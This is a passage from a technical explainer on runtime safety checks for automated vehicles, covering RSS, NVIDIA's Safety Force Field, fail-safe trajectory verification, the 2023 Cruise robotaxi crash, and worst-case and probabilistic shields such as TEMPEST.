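The chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar model, the *Safety Force Field*, in which every road user has a safety procedure, such as braking in a straight line, that ends in a full stop. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow* defines a road user's *claimed set* as the space and time it would probably occupy during this procedure. The car has to act before two claimed sets overlap, because after that the two road users could collide even if both carried out their procedures. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes much the same guarantee as that of RSS, which is that the car will not contribute to an unsafe situation, although others may still hit it.

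RSS measures distances along and across a lane. NVIDIA points out that a car park may have no clear lanes, and that its own method still works there because it compares positions directly. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* objects that NVIDIA's paper explains the safety procedure only through one simple example, and that following that example would make the car drive too cautiously. Mobileye is a competitor, but the objection is relevant because NVIDIA's guarantee depends on the procedure. In RSS, by contrast, anyone can calculate the required distance between cars from the formula.

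### Fail-safe trajectories

A fixed rule such as RSS specifies how the car should respond to certain situations. *Online verification* checks each planned trajectory against the current traffic while the car drives. Althoff and Dolan (2014) presented an early version in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. They calculated the space that the car and other road users could occupy, and tested the method in an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

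The space that other road users could occupy grows quickly with time. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 10 metres of their starting point after five seconds. A car that had to avoid all of these positions throughout its planned trajectory would hardly ever move. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff solve this by requiring only that the car always have a safe fallback manoeuvre.

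In each planning cycle, the program computes every position that other road users could legally reach. It then finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those positions. From there it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place. If it finds one, the car may drive the first part of the intended trajectory. Otherwise, the car keeps to the last verified plan, including its emergency manoeuvre.

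The safety proof is simple. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle, it either has a new verified plan or continues the old one, which already ends safely. The intended trajectory can come from any source, including a neural network, because verification does not depend on how the planner produced it.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) apply the same principle to the backup controller in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The program checks each manoeuvre before relying on it, so engineers do not have to prove in advance that the backup controller is always safe. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally produce unsafe commands still keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding.

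The emergency manoeuvre can be a swerve instead of braking. With the limits that Pek and Althoff set for their test car, braking from 13.9 metres per second before a stationary obstacle takes about 28 metres, including a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Swerving into the next lane takes only about 17 metres, so the program can leave the planner in control for longer if that lane is clear.

### Tests on a BMW

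Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second toward a foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory then stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers simulated. The check took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three cases.

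The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. The researchers designed the situations and controlled how the other road users moved, so the tests mainly show that a real car can follow the computed manoeuvres. The 3/*r* calculation would support a failure rate below about 2.4% only if the experiments had been a random sample of dangerous situations.

To find out how often the program would interfere in ordinary traffic, they recorded four afternoon drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the program checked the driver's motion 6,157 times and found no new fail-safe trajectory in 101 cases, or 1.64%. The researchers examined each one by hand. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

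| Cause | Interventions | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver followed another car too closely | 26 | Yes |
| The position or motion of other road users was very uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The program did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The optimisation software failed to find a solution | 14 | No |
| A car ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

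Although a rate of 1.64% per check is low, the drives took 23 minutes on average, so passengers would probably notice some interventions, even if several in a row count as one. But the effects were mild, as the longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Engineers can also remove most of the causes, for example by adding the right-of-way rules.

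The most common cause of justified corrections is harder to remove. A network trained to imitate human drivers may learn to follow other vehicles as closely as they do, and the program would then have to correct it repeatedly. Developers would do better to train the network to keep the required gap.

A related article, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), by Pek, Althoff and two colleagues, calls the guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others obey traffic rules. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a statement from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff reports that the safety module did not make the car drive any worse in simulations based on everyday traffic. The recorded BMW drive suggests that this result depends on how complete the map and the traffic rules are.

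Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules. Their own method shares much of this weakness, although its predictions can adapt to a road user who has already misbehaved. In the BMW tests, they assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second and that other vehicles accelerate or brake by no more than 5 metres per second squared. A running child or a car in a full emergency stop exceeds these limits. Pek and Althoff also assume that the automated car detects an obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the calculation leaves that person out.

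*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the method into a larger decision system. Each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal plan. If the plan fails the check, the system can try other behaviours before it resorts to the emergency manoeuvre.

### The 2023 Cruise crash

All of these designs rely on a fallback that is safe when the car uses it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events that followed, using investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

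The taxi's first reaction came too late. The woman entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead, while it was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour. Immediate braking would have avoided the collision. The taxi's collision checker predicted a crash only 0.41 seconds before impact, and the braking command followed 0.16 seconds later. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped less than two seconds later.

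The taxi had stopped with the woman underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began a standard pull-over manoeuvre. The taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's motion. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car, without recognising that anyone was there. Without that fault response, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

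Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's taxis had also caused friction with the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews. Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that the standard defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In this case, it would have been safest for the woman if the taxi had stayed where it first stopped. The taxi also did not need to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept the software from recognising this.

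The decision to pull over depended on the same perception software that had just lost track of the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software never identified them as part of a person. A separate rule could have prevented the manoeuvre, for example one that forbids the car to move after a collision if a nearby pedestrian has recently disappeared from its object list. Auto GCAS has a similar precaution and does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. Its developers also ranked their requirements in an unusual order, with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions last.

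Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for a person's permission. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact and knew almost at once what had happened, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a similar crash. That would have prevented the car from dragging the woman, but staying in place can also be wrong, for instance on a railway crossing. A fallback that is right in nearly every case still needs a check for exceptions, which depends on what the car can perceive.

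### Checkers in vehicles on the road

In commercial service, the clearest example of a checker beside a learned driver is the onboard layer that Waymo described in December 2025. The following August, Waymo (2026) called adding it "non-negotiable" for large-scale driverless operation. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, gave the reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end network, but Simplex rests on the same argument.

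The layer is AI-based, so it is not clearly a rule-based checker, though it may contain some fixed rules. If a neural network makes the final judgement, engineers cannot prove the network correct as they can the RSS formula. They have to test how often it accepts a dangerous trajectory and whether it tends to fail in the same situations as the driving network.

The Safety Force Field has explicit rules and is available as software, but this does not show that cars on the road use it. NVIDIA marks the documentation for one release of its development kit, which includes the *Safety Force Field Workflow*, as intended only for test and development.

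## Shields computed against the worst case

In a Simplex design, engineers must know which states still allow the backup controller to prevent a collision. For a car braking in front of a wall, they can find these states with one formula. With pedestrians and other drivers around, the states are much harder to work out by hand, so a shield tool calculates them from a model. The engineer builds the model by listing the possible states, the actions the car can take in each, what can follow each action, and which states are collisions.

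### Driving as a game

The tool treats driving as what computer scientists call a *safety game*, played between the car and its environment. The environment stands for everything the car does not control, such as pedestrians, other drivers and the grip of the road. In each round, the car chooses an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The car loses if a collision ever occurs and wins otherwise.

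The tool treats the environment as an opponent because a strategy that works against the worst opponent also works against any other, including real pedestrians, who do not try to get hit. The engineer therefore needs to know only what can happen, not how likely it is.

In the following six-state game, a car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting. The car is driving fast in the first three states.

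| State | Car's action | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Far | Hold speed | Middle |
| Far | Brake | Stopped |
| Middle | Hold speed | Near |
| Middle | Brake | Stopped, or Near if the road is slippery |
| Near | Hold speed | Past, or Collision if the pedestrian steps out |
| Near | Brake | Stopped, or Collision if the pedestrian steps out |
| Stopped | Wait | Stopped |
| Stopped | Drive on slowly | Past, or Stopped again if the pedestrian steps out |
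| Past | Drive on | Past |
| Collision | None | The game is over |

The tool keeps a list of lost states, which at first contains only Collision. It repeatedly checks the other states and adds any state where every action has at least one outcome on the list.

1. In the first pass it adds Near, because both actions there can end in Collision.
2. In the second pass it adds Middle, because holding speed leads to Near and braking may do so too.
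3. In the third pass it adds nothing. A car in Far can still brake and reach Stopped, and the cars in Stopped and Past also have a safe action. The calculation ends here.

The remaining states (Far, Stopped and Past) form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in this region. In Far, it blocks holding speed and allows braking. In Stopped, it allows both actions.

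In Middle, no collision can happen in the next step, but in the worst case the state is no longer recoverable.

The computing effort grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology that FOCETA partly funded. But even a model of two cars at a crossing, with 51 possible positions and 21 possible speeds for each car, has more than 1.1 million states. The tool does this work before the drive, so on the road the shield only has to look up the current state.

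### Two guarantees

Bloem and colleagues proposed computing shields in this way in 2015, to enforce safety rules on a running system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, because a network in training may try dangerous actions. They described a *pre-shield*, which gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from, and a *post-shield*, which checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield works with any controller, but a pre-shield needs one that can choose from a list.

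The first classical guarantee is that the car never reaches an unsafe state, provided it starts in the winning region and the world behaves as the model allows. Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every outcome of an allowed action is also in the region, so the car stays in the region at every step. As with fail-safe trajectories, the guarantee holds regardless of how the controller works or what it proposes.

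The second guarantee is that the shield never interferes with a safe controller. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a collision, so a controller that takes a blocked action is not safe.

The computed shield meets both guarantees. Either is easy to meet alone, the first by always replacing the controller's commands with those of a safe backup, and the second by never intervening.

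The second guarantee counts a controller as safe only if no behaviour in the model can lead it to a collision. If a controller holds its speed from Far to Past and the pedestrian happens to stay on the pavement, nobody gets hurt, but the controller is still unsafe by this definition. The shield would have made the car brake in Far because the pedestrian could have stepped out. Cano Córdoba points out that an earlier definition overlooked this by requiring a shield to leave alone any drive that stays out of unsafe states. The thesis gives a small game in which the computed shield breaks that rule.

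Whether a shield can meet both guarantees also depends on the kind of requirement. "Never hit anyone" is a safety requirement, which a car violates at a definite moment. A shield enforcing "reach the parking bay at some point" would eventually have to take over from a controller that kept waiting, even though the controller might have driven to the bay one step later. In that case the shield would have interfered with a correct controller, so no shield for such a rule can meet both guarantees.

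Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse model of the car's surroundings, as long as it includes everything that can happen that is relevant to the safety rule. The shield can then enforce the speed limit or stop the car at red lights, while the network learns to drive smoothly and reach its destination quickly. The amount of computation needed to build the shield does not depend on the size of the network.

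### Acting on old information

In the basic game, the car always has the current state. A real car receives its information late because cameras, computers and data connections all take time, so a pedestrian may have moved by the time the shield receives their position.

A shield that allows for delay permits an action only if it is safe in every state the world may be in by now. Suppose a pedestrian was at the edge of the lane when the camera took its last image, and may since have moved into the left or right half of the lane. Steering right is safe if the pedestrian is on the left, and steering left is safe if the pedestrian is on the right, but only braking is safe in both cases. If no action is safe in all the possible states, the tool that computes the shield treats the observed situation itself as unsafe and blocks the actions that lead to it.

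The shield can narrow down the possible current states by storing the car's recent commands. Suppose observations in the six-state game arrive one step late and the latest one is Far. The car is now in Stopped if it has braked since then, or in Middle if it has held its speed, so the shield needs the last command to tell which state the car is in.

The tool builds the rules for longer delays from those for shorter ones. It first solves the game without delay. For a delay of one step, it takes each observed state and last command, finds all the states that could follow, and keeps only the actions that were allowed in all of them. It repeats this for each further step. The number of command sequences it must consider grows quickly. For example, a car with three possible actions has 27 sequences of three commands.

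Cano Córdoba measured the effect of delay in a simple grid game in which a robot collects treasures while a child chases it, and a shield must prevent them from colliding. With a pre-shield and no delay, the robot collected 50.1 treasures in 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 games. With a three-step delay, it collected 30.2, because the shield kept it farther from the child's last known position. Interventions rose from 117 to 182.

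The guarantees do not determine which allowed action a post-shield should substitute, so Cano Córdoba tried two rules in the same game. One moves the robot toward states that are many steps from danger, and the other toward states that would remain safe under a long delay. The two rules chose the same action in most states. With either rule, the post-shield intervened less often than the pre-shield, but the robot collected fewer treasures.

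### Tests in CARLA

Cano Córdoba then tested delay-resilient shields in CARLA, using a more reckless version of the simulator's standard driver. In the first scenario, two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield controls only one of them. In the second, the shielded car approaches a crosswalk with pedestrians.

In each 0.5-second step of the game, a car can coast, or it can accelerate or brake, which changes its speed by 1 metre per second. The model deliberately overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking. Pedestrians can move 1 metre per step in any direction. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian last seen 8 metres away may therefore be 5 metres away, before the shield accounts for the car's own movement.

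The time needed to compute the shields rose steeply with the delay:

| Delay | Two cars at a crossing | Pedestrians at a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

These times are acceptable for a calculation that engineers run once at design time. After the first step of delay, each additional step multiplied the time by about 3.5, so the calculation for a six-step delay would take roughly two hours if the trend continued. Shorter steps would also lengthen the calculation, because the same delay in seconds would span more of them.

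The shields prevented every collision at the crossing, from various starting positions and speeds. Without delay, the car braked once and kept braking until it was out of danger. With longer delays, it braked earlier and for longer in total. The shield also switched on and off repeatedly during a single approach, because it kept guarding against the other car's worst possible behaviour, which then did not occur. A passenger would probably find this unpleasant. At the crosswalk, too, the car braked earlier when the delay was longer.

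The thesis does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot estimate the failure rate from its results. Its definition of a collision at the crossing may also explain some of the early braking. As printed, the definition counts two cars as having collided whenever they are equally far from the crossing, even if both are still 50 metres away.

Occasionally, the car entered a state in which the shield had no allowed action left. The first guarantee rules this out only in the model, which divides the continuous road into steps, each 2 metres long at the crossing. A car travelling at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in one step of the game, so the model rounds its position, and the real car can end up somewhere the game did not predict. The car broke no safety rule in any of these cases. A finer grid would make such cases rarer, but with positions every metre, the model of the crossing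 would have about 4.5 million states, four times as many.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

A shield that only prevents collisions may let a car race toward a wall and brake hard at the last moment. The force on a passenger is proportional to the car's acceleration, and sudden changes in acceleration, called *jerk*, can also cause injuries. Engineers can make an ordinary shield limit acceleration and jerk only by adding speed and acceleration to the model by hand. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) developed a method that calculates speed and acceleration from the car's recent positions.

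If *s*₀ is the current position, *s*₁ the one before it, and so on, and each step lasts one unit of time, then

- speed = *s*₀ − *s*₁
- acceleration = *s*₀ − 2*s*₁ + *s*₂
- jerk = *s*₀ − 3*s*₁ + 3*s*₂ − *s*₃.

Suppose a car is at positions 0, 6, 12 and 13 in four successive steps. Its speed falls from 6 to 1, so its acceleration in the last step is 1 − 6 = −5. The acceleration in the step before was zero, so the jerk is also −5. If the limits are 8 for speed, 4 for acceleration and 6 for jerk, the car breaks only the acceleration limit.

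A limit on jerk depends on four positions, so the tool has to solve the game over sequences of positions instead of single ones. The finished shield needs to store only the last three positions, because the fourth is the next one, which it is about to check. Cano and colleagues prove that some games cannot be won with a shorter memory.

The number of sequences is the main obstacle. A grid of 101 by 19 cells has more than 13 trillion sequences of four positions, although most are impossible because the car cannot jump across the grid. Cano and colleagues reduce the number further by solving the game in stages. They start with position alone, then add the speed limit, and discard every sequence that is already lost before they consider acceleration. In one large test, this removed about 90% of the candidates at each later stage and cut the computing time from 48 to 19 seconds. The staged method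 gave no advantage in a test where it removed no candidates. On the largest grid with looser limits, none of the methods finished within the 60 seconds allowed.

To see how the shields affect driving, Cano and colleagues simulated a car approaching a wall. In this model the car can choose any speed up to a maximum at every step, so without a limit on acceleration it can stop dead from full speed. The table gives the average number of violations per run:

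| Limits enforced by the shield | Speed | Acceleration | Jerk | Change in jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 2.50 | 3.55 | 5.45 |
| Speed and acceleration | 0 | 0 | 2.35 | 8.25 |
| Speed, acceleration and jerk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the first guarantee, since the simulated car follows the same rules as the model. A shield that limited only speed allowed several violations of every other limit in each run. Adding a limit on acceleration removed the acceleration violations but increased violations of the limit on the change in jerk from 5.45 to 8.25. One likely reason is that the car drove more slowly and so took more steps to finish, with more chances to break the limit. Limiting acceleration therefore does not guarantee a smooth ride.

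These tests used a simple grid on which the car can move only forward and to one side. Cano and colleagues leave open how such a shield would affect the continuous motion of a real car.

### When the pedestrian might always step out

Planning for the worst case can make a car very slow. Suppose a person stands 1 metre from the side of a moving car and can walk at 2 metres per second in any direction, as in the CARLA model. That person could reach the car in half a second, so a shield that rules out any contact with a moving car has to keep the car slow enough to stop within that time. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its speed must not exceed 1 metre per second, which is slower than normal walking. If the shield's information is also half a second old, the car has to stand still until the person moves away.

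Harder braking helps only in part. At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking available to the FOCETA parking system, the car could pass the same person at up to 3.5 metres per second, which is above its top speed. But if its information were half a second old, it would again have to stand still. In a car park, the shield would also have to allow for people it cannot see, because someone could be standing in any gap between parked cars.

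Cano Córdoba's crosswalk shield avoided this standstill by defining danger more leniently. A state was unsafe only if the car was moving faster than 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. The car could therefore creep past people, and touching someone at 2 metres per second would not have broken the rule. This may be a reasonable compromise, but it makes the first guarantee weaker than "no collisions".

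In the six-state game, one line of the model can determine whether the car ever leaves the crosswalk. In Stopped, driving on slowly was safe because the car could stop again if the pedestrian stepped out. If the engineer decides that a pedestrian could also step directly in front of the bumper, driving on slowly can lead to Collision, so the shield blocks it and the car waits forever. Both guarantees still hold, because the rule forbids collisions but does not require the car to arrive.

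Cano Córdoba concludes that this caution makes the car less useful, may reduce users' trust in it and raises doubts about whether worst-case shields are practical, especially when information is delayed. Engineers can make the car faster by removing unlikely moves from the model, but then the guarantee no longer covers a pedestrian who makes one of them. They can instead keep those moves and give each a probability, as TEMPEST does, so that the shield intervenes only when the risk is too high.

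## How TEMPEST computes a shield from probabilities

Unlike a worst-case shield, a *probabilistic shield* blocks an action only if it makes a violation too likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced these shields for reinforcement learning. Its preprint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, credits Bouton and colleagues with independently developing a similar method for automated driving.

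Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) presented TEMPEST, the first available tool for computing shields, which they developed with funding from FOCETA. TEMPEST builds on Storm, a *probabilistic model checker*, which calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a formula. Engineers give TEMPEST a model, a safety property and a threshold, and it returns a table of the allowed or corrected actions for every state in the model.

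### The model

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if a walking pedestrian is more likely to enter the road than a standing one, the engineer has to make walking and standing separate states.

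Suppose a car approaches a crossing. In the state Near, keeping its speed leads to a crash with probability 0.1, and braking with probability 0.002. One step earlier, in the state Far, keeping its speed takes the car to Near, and braking stops it safely. Engineers write such models in the language of PRISM, another probabilistic model checker. The main lines for this example are:

```
[keep]  s=far  -> 1: (s'=near);
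[brake] s=far  -> 1: (s'=safe);
[keep]  s=near -> 0.1: (s'=crash) + 0.9: (s'=safe);
[brake] s=near -> 0.002: (s'=crash) + 0.998: (s'=safe);
```

Each line gives an action, the state in which the car can take it, and the possible next states with their probabilities.

TEMPEST also accepts *stochastic games*, in which a worst-case opponent chooses the action in some states, as the environment does in a safety game. This helps when engineers know what could happen but not how likely it is. For example, if they have measured how often the road is slippery but have no data on pedestrians, they can assign probabilities to the road's grip and let the opponent choose the pedestrian's movements.

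Jansen and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting what the other agents did in similar situations. If 10 of 100 pedestrians in the same position stepped out, the estimate is 0.1. With so few observations, the true probability could easily be from 0.05 to 0.18, but the model checker treats 0.1 as exact. Engineers need far more observations to estimate a probability as small as 0.002.

### The safety property and its horizon

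The engineer writes the safety property in a temporal logic with probabilities. A typical one is

⟨⟨shield⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ G≤14 ¬crash ].

Here G means "always" over the next 14 steps, and ¬ means "not". Pmax=? is a query for the car's highest possible probability of avoiding a crash during those steps, and ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩ denotes the player whose actions the shield controls.

The number of steps is called the *horizon*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, explains that probabilistic shields usually need a finite horizon because even a very unlikely event becomes almost certain if the car drives for long enough. At a risk of 0.002 per crossing, a car has only a 13.5% chance of getting through 1,000 crossings without a crash. This chance approaches zero as the number of crossings grows, so over an infinite horizon every action would look equally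 unsafe. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in the model build up over a long horizon.

If the horizon is short, the calculation can miss a crash that the car can no longer avoid. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 14 metres per second needs 7 seconds to stop, or 14 steps of half a second. With a horizon of 10 steps, the calculation ends while the car is still moving at 4 metres per second, so it does not count a collision with an obstacle in the last 4 metres of the stopping distance.

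### Calculating the safety values

The *safety value* of an action in a state is the highest probability of staying safe over the horizon once the car has taken that action. TEMPEST calculates it by *value iteration*, which starts with a horizon of zero and adds one step at a time. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the best probability of staying safe for *k* steps from state *s*, and *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) the safety value of action *a* there. With no steps left, *V*₀ is 1 in every safe state and 0 in every unsafe one. For each further step,

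*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′), where the sum runs over all next states *s*′,

*V*ₖ(*s*) = the largest *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) of any available action.

Unsafe states always keep the value 0. In states where the opponent moves, the tool takes the smallest value instead of the largest.

In the example, the calculation needs two rounds:

| State | Action | Safety value over 1 step | Safety value over 2 steps |
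|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Keep speed | 1 | 0.998 |
| Far | Brake | 1 | 1 |
| Near | Keep speed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Near | Brake | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Over one step, both actions in Far are perfectly safe because neither can cause an immediate crash. In the second round, keeping speed in Far leads to Near, so it gets Near's best value, 0.998. The values for Near stay the same because a car that has passed the crossing or stopped remains safe in this model.

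The value 0.998 for keeping speed in Far holds only if the car then brakes in Near. If it kept its speed there too, its chance of staying safe would be only 0.9. TEMPEST computes every safety value as if the car will drive as safely as possible afterwards, but a shield may allow less safe actions at each later step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a shield does not limit the total risk.

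The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, as with a worst-case shield, but it also grows with the horizon. With a horizon of 14 steps, value iteration on a model the size of Cano Córdoba's model of two cars at a crossing would calculate about 48 million safety values. An ordinary computer can manage this if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

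The engineer sets a threshold to decide which actions are safe enough. TEMPEST offers two kinds. For a horizon of *k* steps, an action passes

- an *absolute threshold* γ if *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) ≥ γ
- a *relative threshold* λ if *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) ≥ λ · *V*ₖ(*s*).

An absolute threshold is the same in every state, while a relative one depends on the best action available in each state. We can see the difference by adding a state called Emergency, in which a pedestrian has already stepped out just ahead of the car. The best action there, braking, has a safety value of only 0.6.

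| State | Action | Safety value | Absolute threshold 0.9 | Relative threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Keep speed | 0.998 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Far | Brake | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Near | Keep speed | 0.9 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Near | Brake | 0.998 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Emergency | Keep speed | 0.25 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Emergency | Swerve | 0.58 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Emergency | Brake | 0.6 | Blocked | Allowed |

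With the relative threshold, the limit in Near is 0.95 × 0.998 ≈ 0.948, so the shield blocks keeping speed. In Emergency the limit is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the shield allows both braking and swerving. With the absolute threshold of 0.9, the shield blocks all three actions in Emergency. In Near it allows keeping speed, because that action's value is exactly 0.9 and TEMPEST blocks only actions with values below the threshold.

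A worst-case shield would make the car brake in Far, since both actions in Near can end in a crash. The shield with the relative threshold lets the car drive on in Far and brake in Near, so the car loses less time when nobody steps out, but the crash risk is 0.002 per crossing. This would be far too high for a real car, which would crash about every 50 days at ten crossings a day. A relative threshold of 0.999 would make the car brake in Far.

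Cano Córdoba points out that any action passing an absolute threshold also passes a relative one with the same number, because the best value in a state is never above 1. The absolute threshold is therefore stricter, especially in dangerous states. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but it treats Emergency like any other state. With an absolute threshold, the lack of an acceptable action is a useful warning that the car is in serious danger.

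The original rule by Jansen and colleagues compares probabilities of a violation instead of probabilities of staying safe. It allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no higher than the lowest risk available, where δ is between 0 and 1. In Far, braking has no risk, so the rule blocks keeping speed for every δ above zero, even though the risk is tiny. In Emergency, the lowest risk is 0.4, so with δ = 0.5 the rule allows risks of up to 0.8, and the car may keep its speed despite a 75% chance of a crash. TEMPEST's relative threshold avoids blocking tiny risks in safe states, and it avoids allowing huge risks in dangerous states if λ is close to 1.

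### Pre-shields, post-shields and the lookup table

TEMPEST can turn the same safety values into a pre-shield or a post-shield. The pre-shield's list for a state is

pre(*s*) = all actions *a* that pass in state *s*.

If the controller chooses action *a*, the post-shield's output is

post(*s*, *a*) = *a* if *a* passes in state *s*, and *f*(*s*, *a*) otherwise.

The engineer chooses the replacement rule *f*. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the acceptable action that the trained controller rates highest. The last option disturbs the controller's plan least. Fixed braking is the simplest, but it might not meet the threshold when another car is close behind, so the engineer should check that it does wherever the shield might use it.

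If no action passes an absolute threshold, the pre-shield in the 2026 version of TEMPEST allows only the action with the lowest risk, or several if they tie. In Emergency, the car would have to brake, even though braking has only a 60% chance of avoiding a crash.

TEMPEST stores its results in a lookup table. With the relative threshold of 0.95, the table for the crossing contains these entries:

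| State | Pre-shield: allowed actions | Post-shield: chosen action → action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Far | Keep speed (0.998), brake (1) | Keep speed → keep speed; brake → brake |
| Near | Brake (0.998) | Keep speed → brake; brake → brake |

While the car drives, a program converts the current measurements into a state of the model and looks up the entry for that state, without calculating any probabilities.

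A post-shield can distort a controller's training. Suppose the controller chooses to keep its speed, the shield brakes instead, and the car earns a reward for stopping safely. If the training program credits this reward to keeping speed, the controller learns to keep its speed when it should brake. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

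### Optimal shields

Some goals have no clear limit between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For example, a traffic light should keep queues short, but no particular queue length is a violation. For such goals, TEMPEST can compute an *optimal shield*, a post-shield that balances better performance against a penalty for interfering with the controller.

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, give a simple form of this calculation. Let *c*₁ be the performance cost in a step, such as the number of cars in the longest queue. Let *c*₂ be the interference cost, which is 1 if the shield changes the command and 0 if it does not. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the shield minimises the long-run average of

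*w* · *c*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *c*₂.

With *w* = 0.2, changing a command adds a penalty of 0.8. If the change makes the longest queue one car shorter for five steps, it reduces the queue penalty by 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the shield should intervene. If the queue is shorter for only three steps, the reduction is 0.6, and the shield should leave the command alone. A higher *w* makes the shield intervene more often.

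To predict these long-run costs, Pranger and colleagues also model how likely the controller is to issue each command, which a safety shield does not need to know. An optimal shield also sets no limit on the probability of a crash. Even if an engineer assigned crashes a very high cost, the shield would still weigh them against the other costs. A safety shield is therefore more suitable for a rule such as "never hit a pedestrian".

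Optimal shields were one reason for building TEMPEST. The existing program PRISM-games can calculate long-run averages only if one of the players can get from any state to every part of the model where play could continue forever. TEMPEST does not have this restriction, which rules out driving models with a crash state because the car cannot leave that state.

### Tests in mazes and warehouses

Jansen and colleagues tested their first probabilistic shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The shield looked 10 steps ahead. The table gives the results over 300 training games for each maze:

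| Maze size | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
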